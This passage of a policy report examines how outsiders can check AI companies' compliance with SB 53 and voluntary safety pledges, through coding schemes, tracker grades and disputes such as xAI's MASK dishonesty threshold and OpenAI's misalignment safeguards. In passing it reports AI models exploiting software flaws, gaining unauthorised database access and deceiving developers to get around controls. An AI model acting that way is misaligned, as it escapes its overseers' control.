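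Later work weakened the model. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. In a laboratory test, Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved participants between two such groups and found that they responded to the incentives, but their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

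Other researchers explain the same facts differently. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) propose that regulators tolerate a violation in one area to win compliance in another. Suppose a firm has two duties, each costing 15 to meet, and the maximum penalty is 10 for each. It will violate both. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation provided the firm meets the other duty, the firm can spend 15 to avoid penalties of 20, and it commits one violation instead of two. An outsider who finds an unpunished violation may therefore be seeing part of such a deal. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics have emphasised social norms and company cultures that favour compliance.

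The paradox may also be smaller than it looked. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examined enforcement data from Norway, where the authorities inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found. Minor violations, which the authorities treated leniently, were common. Serious violations were rarer, and the authorities could credibly threaten harsh punishment for them. This is roughly what the standard model predicts. Norway is one country, but the finding suggests it is useful to ask what would happen to a company that seriously broke a rule, even if none has yet.

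The EU's enforcement steps for AI could give the Commission some of the leverage Harrington describes, because a company that cooperates can stay in informal dialogue while an uncooperative one faces formal proceedings. This depends on the AI Office checking companies often enough to know which ones are cooperating, and it has few staff. The Commission also supervises some of the same companies under the Digital Services Act and competition law, which leaves room for regulatory dealing. California's law offers little room for leverage or dealing, since it can be enforced only through a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

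### When a rule asks for little

High compliance may also mean that a rule demands little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation*. Other scholars had observed that states mostly keep their agreements with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The board member decides that rehearsals are useless because both orchestras make few mistakes, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

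For treaties, they call the equivalent of musical difficulty the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from their conduct at signing, or by extending the earlier trend. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as the agreed cut gets larger. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

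Several of their cases fit the argument. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. Members of the old GATT trade system used sanctions once, while its more demanding successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation almost automatically. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious and weakly enforced, and its parties broke it repeatedly.

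The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War fit less well with the claim that deep agreements need punishment. The START treaty cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but suggest they may be shallower than they look because the Soviet political system behind the earlier build-up had collapsed. That may be right, but the claim is hard to refute if a deep agreement can be reclassified as shallow after the fact. Their evidence shows more convincingly that high compliance proves little than that deep agreements always need punishment.

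Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, defended the optimistic view three years earlier. They argue that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties, but that a tendency to comply is a useful working assumption. Governments save effort by following an existing rule instead of reconsidering it each time, and their bureaucracies run on rules. When states fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, limited capacity or changed conditions. Large companies also have routines and legal departments, so the argument carries over to AI fairly well. A company that breaks an AI rule may have misread an ambiguous duty rather than ignored it.

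Chayes and Chayes's account of negotiation also complicates the claim that states only promise what they would do anyway. They argue that states discover and revise their interests while they negotiate. If so, some of the change happens before the treaty is signed, and a comparison that starts at signing will miss it. Likewise, a company that improves its testing because of a pending AI bill will look as if it would have done so anyway.

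The starting figures should therefore depend on the depth of the AI rule. A company that had already published a safety framework to keep its Seoul promise had little left to do when SB 53 required one, so "done anyway" deserves a high starting figure for that duty. It deserves a lower one for the duty to send California confidential risk summaries every three months, which a company would probably not have volunteered. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, adds that resistance is likely to be more common where violations are hard to detect and rules are costly to satisfy. The analyst should give "ignored" and "met only on paper" higher starting figures for costly duties that outsiders cannot observe.

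### Whether the rule is met, whether it is the cause, and whether it helps

Harrington, Downs and their critics address different questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The most basic question is whether the company meets the rule, and the answer depends on how compliance is measured and what the rule requires. An early White House study, which Heyes cites, found that 65% of industrial sources violated US air pollution limits, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time. Compliance therefore looks much better when measured by time than by the number of plants. If a law requires only a document, a company that publishes an adequate one has complied, even if nothing else changed. If the law also requires the company to follow the document, publishing it is not enough.

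A company whose conduct matches a rule may be responding to pressure from the rule, or it might have acted the same way without it. The difference may not matter to a customer checking a supplier, but it matters to a legislator deciding whether to keep, copy or strengthen the rule. The legislator therefore needs comparisons with companies or periods that the rule did not cover.

Obeying a rule may also fail to reduce the harm it targets. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Stricter rules do not always help. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a tougher standard leads violators to spend more on lawyers and less on cleaning up, so pollution rises. For the safety frameworks under SB 53, the danger is closer to the whaling case, since the developer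 chooses its own thresholds and could fully comply with a weak framework. People could eventually tell from whale numbers that the quotas were too high, but there is no similar count for catastrophic AI risks because the events are meant never to happen.

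## Splitting a rule into checks an outsider can make

Since a company can meet some of a rule's duties while ignoring others, an analyst should list each duty before gathering evidence. For each one, the analyst should write down what an outsider would see if the company obeyed it and what they would see if the company ignored it. If the two entries are the same, outside evidence can't show whether the company obeyed that duty.

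The list of checks should follow the wording of the law closely. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a safety framework. An outsider can directly check only the last of these duties, publication.

### The duties in SB 53

| Duty | What an outsider sees if the company obeys | What an outsider sees if it does not | Visibility |
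|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | A framework on the company's website that covers all ten required topics, and a justification within 30 days of any material change | No framework, missing topics, or a changed text with no reason given | Public |
| Follow the framework | Model cards that describe the tests, safeguards and outside reviews it promises | A release without a promised test, or a staff account of a skipped step, but often nothing | Partly visible |
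| Publish a report at release | A report dated no later than the release, with seven basic facts and four summaries about risk | A model on sale with a late or incomplete report, or none | Public |
| Send confidential risk summaries | Nothing, unless the company mentions them | Nothing | Hidden |
| Report critical incidents | At most, a contribution to combined yearly figures from 2027 | Perhaps news of an incident, with no way to tell whether the state heard of it from the company | Hidden |
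| Protect whistleblowers | Staff who confirm that they received notice of their rights and have an anonymous channel | A leaked contract that bans disclosure, or a lawsuit over retaliation | Partly visible |
| Make no false statements | Later documents, tests and staff accounts that agree with what the company said | A contradiction between them | Partly visible |

Even the two public duties can mislead. An analyst can check the framework against the ten required topics, which include how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased model weights. The company may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, so an unexplained gap counts against it.

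The release report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. A model that staff use in-house for months needs no report, and neither does one shared mainly for testing, so a missing report for an unreleased model is not a violation. A search for a separate report can also miss facts that the developer has put in its model card.

To find out whether a company follows its framework, an analyst has to turn the framework into a list of duties that an outsider can check. If the company promises that outside experts will test each new model, for example, the model card should describe what those experts did. But the company writes the model card, so a match shows only that the two documents are consistent, and a company that complied only on paper would make them consistent too.

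A lack of public information about confidential risk summaries doesn't show whether a company has submitted them. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a submission portal, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the public cannot see who uses it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a developer could also understate its risks if nobody outside can check its reports. It considers the incentive to mislead weak because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves wrong. That record deters a company only if the company expects someone to check it later.

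Incidents are nearly as hard to check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Even alarming events like these may not be reportable under SB 53. Unless an event involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, it counts as a critical safety incident only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The yearly figures could expose a failure only if they showed no incidents for a period in which an event plainly met a definition. That would mean either the developer had not reported the event or the office had not yet reviewed it. Members of the public can report incidents too, though the office may choose not to review their reports.

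An outsider can check whistleblower protection only through people who work, or used to work, at the company. They can confirm whether the company gave them the required notice and, if it is a large developer, whether it runs the required anonymous channel and sends monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. From 2027 the Attorney General must produce combined yearly figures on these employees' reports, but a low number may only reflect how few people qualify.

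Outsiders can identify a false statement when other evidence contradicts it. Even then, SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a mistaken claim is not proof of a violation. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state calls deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than anything in SB 53, so an analyst should check which laws the complaint invokes before counting the suit as a case under the statute. The analyst should also record the complaint's contents as allegations until a court rules.

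### Scoring 16 companies on their White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight pledges that companies made at the White House from 2023 onward into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the pledges. The pledge to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators covering secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. The paper scores all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024.

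The researchers had 480 scores to assign, one for each of 30 indicators at each of 16 companies. They first collected each company's main documents, such as model cards, safety policies and blog posts. A script then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and the researchers reviewed the pages it returned and compiled the sources for each score. They accepted only what the companies themselves had deliberately released by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every item, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

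The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, part of that group's higher score reflects things the companies would have done anyway.

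Model-weight security scored worst, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The paper's charts and one passage instead put the average at 23%, and the charts show ten companies at zero. The difference comes from the software company Palantir, which gets all three points in the charts but none in the written results. The overall average is about 53% either way.

Watermarking, by contrast, scored 92%, mainly because companies that make no audio or images received full marks for a pledge that did not apply to them. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average would fall to about 47%. Inapplicable pledges could also lower a score, since a company that hardly develops models could receive zero for not describing how it protects model weights.

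### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the search found no public evidence good enough to earn the point, either because a company's documents fell short or because it had no relevant documents. Wang and colleagues say this, and add that only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, committed companies to publishing anything. A company could therefore keep the other seven pledges and score zero on all of them.

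Reading a zero as "not done" is therefore a mistake, and the size of the mistake depends on the duty. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a company secures its model weights. Companies that do might publish the details 40% of the time, since some fear helping thieves, and companies that don't might publish something convincing 5% of the time. If a company publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and the probability that the weights are secure falls only from 50% to 39%.

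Now suppose the duty is to publish a report, and a careful search would find an existing report 95% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the company complied falls from 50% to about 5%. An outsider can treat a missing SB 53 framework as strong evidence of noncompliance, but not a missing account of security practices under the White House pledges.

The scores are also old, because they describe the public record at the end of 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or SB 53 applied. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised a safety policy at or after the Seoul summit had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That month Anthropic released a separate framework for SB 53, announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Future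 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

The 53% figure is therefore not a current rate of compliance. The weight-security result is especially out of date for large frontier developers, because SB 53 now requires their frameworks to describe how they secure unreleased weights, so an omission that meant little in 2024 could now be a violation.

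### When the wording is too vague to check

Some promises are too vague for an outsider to check, even when the company publishes everything about them. If a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and that the company will name the laboratory, outsiders can see that a release with no named laboratory breaks the promise. If the framework promises only to consider outside testing as appropriate, a release can comply whether or not an outside laboratory tested the model.

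In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Discretionary phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the strongest provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

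Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

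The criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company meets 18% of its legal duties. The study took each framework at face value, without checking whether the company followed it, so it is sound evidence of how checkable the texts were but not of how the companies behaved. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

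SB 53 may even encourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what would count as a breach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing the law. Unless the state demands more detail, an outsider will often have to record that a company's promise cannot be checked, which reflects the rule's drafting as much as the company.

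### Rules for coding the evidence

The analyst should write the criteria before looking at what companies have published. Someone who already knows what a favoured company released can easily set criteria that the company just meets. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria as they scored and found disagreements. That is understandable when pledges are as loose as "protecting children", but it lets early results shape the test. A trial run on a few companies avoids much of the problem if the analyst then freezes the criteria and scores everything again.

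*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies change their frameworks, comes close to this procedure. The first pass through the documents raised six questions about the coding rules. Zhu settled them in a second version of the rules, froze it, and ran the whole pass three more times. Zhu also applied a strict and a lenient test to the same evidence and published both results. The lenient test cut the main figure by more than half, which shows how much that figure depends on the choice of test.

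The choice of criteria can also reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a commitment tracker that looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Every search needs a log of where the analyst looked, with which terms and on what date, and a saved copy of each document. Wang and colleagues found that companies often take pages down or bury them several layers deep. Without a log, nobody can tell a thorough search that found nothing from a careless one. The log should also cover a search for contrary evidence, which their method left out. They used a script to look for company actions that might fit each pledge, and gave credit for a relevant step even when other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its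 platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This method scores pledges consistently, but it cannot identify a company that complies only on paper.

Two people should score everything separately, and they should report how often they agreed before discussing the differences. Wang and colleagues agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%, which they call substantial. With yes-or-no scores, however, two people agree often by luck. If each said "yes" about 53% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement on about 50% of items. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

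kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here is about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team's discussion will have fixed many errors, but another team could reasonably have scored many items differently.

An AI model can serve as a cheap second coder, with limits. Zhu used language models to recode the evidence, and their codes nearly always matched the final codes on whether a change to a framework was material. On how openly the company had announced the change, agreement was only about 0.6 on a similar chance-corrected scale, below the 0.667 minimum the scale's inventor sets for even tentative conclusions. No human besides Zhu coded the documents, and models can produce matching codes because they share a misreading.

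Finally, "unknown" needs its own code. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of when AI companies pass users' conversations to the authorities, shows how this works. Three evaluators sorted the policies of six companies, and "did not state" was a separate category that meant only that the condition was missing from the documents they had found. A full set of codes for an AI rule could look like this:

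| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The evidence meets the written criterion | A framework that covers all ten SB 53 topics |
| No | Evidence shows a breach, or a logged search fails to find a document that the rule makes public | A large developer's new frontier model on sale with no release report |
| Unknown | The search found nothing, and an obedient company might also have left no trace | Confidential risk summaries |
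| Not applicable | The duty does not cover this company or model | A release report for a model used only in-house |
| Too vague | No observation could contradict the promise | A promise to consider outside testing as appropriate |

A finding of "not applicable" needs evidence too, because the company may have decided for itself that the rule does not cover it, as employers often do under New York City's Local Law 144.

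The analyst should then report the number of duties under each code. If a large developer has met both public duties in SB 53 and a thorough search turns up nothing on the other five, an accurate entry would be "two met, five unknown". A single compliance rate would be 29% if the unknowns were counted as failures and 100% if they were left out.

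## Reading what AI companies publish, and what they later change

Scoring a company's duties once shows only how things stood that day. Frontier developers release several models a year and keep rewriting their safety frameworks, so an outsider also needs a record of what each document used to promise. Commitment trackers keep this record by saving dated copies of frameworks and model cards before companies replace them. They can then compare a safety report's date with the model's release date, the model card with the framework's promises, and each version of the framework with the one before.

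The simplest tool for tracking policy changes is an archive of each version. *Published company policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic issued four between September 2023 and May 2025 and the other five from February 2026 onward. The archive shows how often the text changed, but someone still has to read the versions to learn whether a promise got weaker.

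Software can detect changes, but it also picks up trivial ones. On 11 August 2026, the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework when the only difference was that the web page now featured another article. Counting logged updates would therefore overstate how often the framework was revised.

### Two trackers that give grades

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It reported in a press release that ten of the 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. At least four of the ten therefore fell short without failing outright, so the ten include companies with incomplete policies as well as companies with none. The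 grades also reflect how good Midas thought each policy was, so a low grade could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise with a weak policy.

Midas also runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Most of the cases below appear there, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives Midas's view of them. Midas campaigns for stricter rules, so an analyst should treat its findings as allegations and check them against the companies' documents and replies.

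The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index uses a more elaborate method. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and the institute lists the company's grade as a C+ in one place, so OpenAI's apparent drop from a C+ the previous winter means little.

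The graders are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates worried about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the seven experts agreed.

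Companies earn some of the credit for paperwork. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, yet each received a D- for safety frameworks, partly for signing commitments and having safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, received a D. On other indicators, companies earn marks for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company could meet every legal duty and still lose marks on both. The institute also says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

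The index is therefore a rough guide to which companies disclose more, but it is a poor measure of whether any of them obeys a particular rule. It also uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for safety frameworks and draws on AI Lab Watch for safety research, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

### A disputed clause: GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to get that label. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold for "High", but could not rule it out.

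Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the label requires the company, among other duties, to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It wrote in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it shows that its protections are sufficient.

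OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company added that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group whose president sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, said the text did not look ambiguous.

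The framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI's condition appears in the column that describes the risk, but not in the neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make about a misaligned model in a Safeguards Report. That suggests OpenAI was supposed to write the report and make that argument in it, not skip the report because the model lacked autonomy.

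An interpretation written before the dispute is especially useful, because nobody yet had a side to defend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, said the clause "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The critics' interpretation was therefore the more natural one, though a careful reader already had doubts about it.

OpenAI's defence has a second weakness. Even as OpenAI reads it, the exemption depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company conceded that it had no robust test for that. OpenAI applied the stricter label when it could not rule out High cyber capability, but it relied on proxies and applied the looser rule when it could not properly measure autonomy. An analyst who scores the duty twice, as Zhu did with framework changes, would enter "no" on the strict reading and "unknown" on the lenient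 one.

OpenAI disclosed and explained the gap in the system card itself, which counts in its favour, because a company that simply ignored its framework would have had little reason to draw attention to the clause. But OpenAI could have corrected the framework's wording before the release, as SB 53 allows. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the reply is not evidence either way.

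### Late reports and unclear releases: two Gemini models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. About three weeks later it posted a six-page card, and a longer report followed in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers signed a letter in August accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to report publicly on its models' risks. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

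That reply addresses whether testing took place, but the complaint was mainly about when and how fully Google reported it. The company had called the first version a "preview" and promised a fuller report with the final one, so the disagreement depends partly on what counts as a release. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as when the public gets access. That is the best definition for outsiders, because anyone can verify the date.

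The same gap would now be much more serious under SB 53, because the law's exception for models shared mainly for testing would be hard to apply to a preview that anyone could use.

Companies can also decide that no report is due. Nolan notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models performed better. That argument would not be enough under a law with a computing threshold. An analyst should record a company's stated reason for omitting a report and compare it with the rule's definition.

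Gemini 3 Deep Think is a harder case. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of this mode. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When Midas asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. In reply to a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

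The inference is plausible but unproven. The jump in score is weaker evidence than it looks because Deep Think uses more computing on each answer and should beat the standard mode even with the same underlying model. Google's second reply also matters because, if the company did run new evaluations, it may have met the promise to evaluate without publishing anything. The best code for that promise is therefore "unknown". Whether Google owed a separate report at release depends on which model users had, which only Google's records could show.

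### A numerical limit: xAI's dishonesty threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives outsiders something more definite to check. Gallagher reports that it published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller one in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

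xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, which acts on its own, than with a chatbot. That is a reasonable argument about risk. The more useful question for compliance is whether the framework exempted coding models before xAI released one. If it did not, the company broke its own limit, and the explanation is an exception made for the occasion. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the breach would have been of a promise and not of the law.

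xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports at 49%. She calls this an "honesty rate", but since she places it just below the threshold, she presumably means dishonesty. A score that close to the limit may mean that the company improved the model until it passed, which is what a limit is for. It may also mean that the company chose favourable test settings or trained the model for this benchmark. Or it may be luck. On a test with 1,000 questions, for example, the standard error near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model at 49% is hard to distinguish from one at 51%. To choose among these, an outsider would need to rerun the test, preferably with questions the company has not seen.

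Outsiders could catch xAI only because its promise included a specific number. A company with a vaguer promise could release the same model and never appear on Watchtower.

### Weaker promises and second documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to putting specific safeguards in place, or pausing, if a model reached certain capabilities. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause when the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

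Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan's commercial reason and Karnofsky's concern about the integrity of the tests can both be true. Karnofsky's account also matters for judging other companies, because if a strict rule makes it tempting to find a model harmless, a record of models that all fell below the threshold is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

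The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Of these conditions, the public acknowledgement is the one an outsider can check.

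A company may weaken a promise to accommodate a particular model or as part of a general change of policy. The best way to tell is to apply the old text to the next model. If the model would have met the old promise, a general change of policy is more likely. If the model would have broken it, and the edit came a few weeks before the model's release, the most likely explanation is that the company was avoiding the old promise. This test requires archived versions of the text, and it works only where the old wording was precise enough to show whether a model would break it.

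Anthropic also has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it released for SB 53. Gallagher describes the SB 53 document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If so, California can hold Anthropic to the weaker document, while the company can rewrite the stronger one without publishing a justification. The February 2026 edit therefore removed a promise that the state probably could not have enforced.

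This arrangement is legal and could have an innocent explanation, since a company may want to try ambitious safety rules without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. It still looks like a way around the purpose of SB 53, which relies on developers to write their own standards. If Anthropic follows the stricter voluntary policy, the law is unlikely to be the reason, because the policy goes beyond what the law requires.

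Like Anthropic, OpenAI has more than one text. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Before scoring a company, an analyst has to establish which document it has designated as its framework under the law. The analyst then has to score the others separately, as voluntary promises.

### Acts that cost the company something

A delay or a cancelled project is stronger evidence than a new policy, because a company can publish a policy without changing what it does. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing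 power as the work it monitored.

Under the framework, if a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. By 18 August it had paused many Astra workloads, but some training and evaluation continued under its strictest security rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical label in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September.

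This meets the framework only if those rules count as the safeguards it specifies. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and in August 2026 it still described that update as future work. The pause is good evidence that the company made a real sacrifice to slow down, but it does not show that OpenAI followed its rule exactly.

It also does not show that the rule was the reason for the pause. OpenAI gave two causes, Astra's abilities and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company might react to an incident like that even without a framework or a law. Outsiders also depend on OpenAI's account of the pause, although anyone would be able to see a product delay.

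Admissions that embarrass a company deserve extra weight, because a company that only wanted to look compliant would have reason to leave them out. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests before deployment had missed.

The table matches each signal to the explanations from earlier in the report, with a check that can expose a false reading.

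| Signal | Explanation it favours | Other possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report by the release date | Obeyed under pressure, or done anyway | A punctual report with little behind it | Did the company report this promptly before the rule? |
| Report weeks after release | Ignored | A dispute over what counts as a release | When did the public first get access? |
| Reason for a deviation, given at release | Obeyed, on a disputed reading | A convenient reading chosen late | How did people read the text before the dispute? |
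| Reason given only after a complaint | Avoided or ignored | Poor communication | Does the older text contain the exception? |
| Promise weakened just before a release | Avoided | Repair of a rule that did not work | Would the new model have broken the old text? |
| Strict voluntary policy, thin binding one | Avoided | Caution about legal risk | Which of the two does the company's conduct match? |
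| Delayed release or paused training | Obeyed under pressure, or done anyway | An accident or technical trouble | Does the delay match what the text required? |

### Asking the company

Asking companies directly can sometimes fill gaps in what they publish. The largest published attempt concerns the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, in which 27 technology companies made eight promises about deceptive AI content in elections. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, drew on companies' replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, their updates on the accord's website, and their answers to the center's own request in December 2024.

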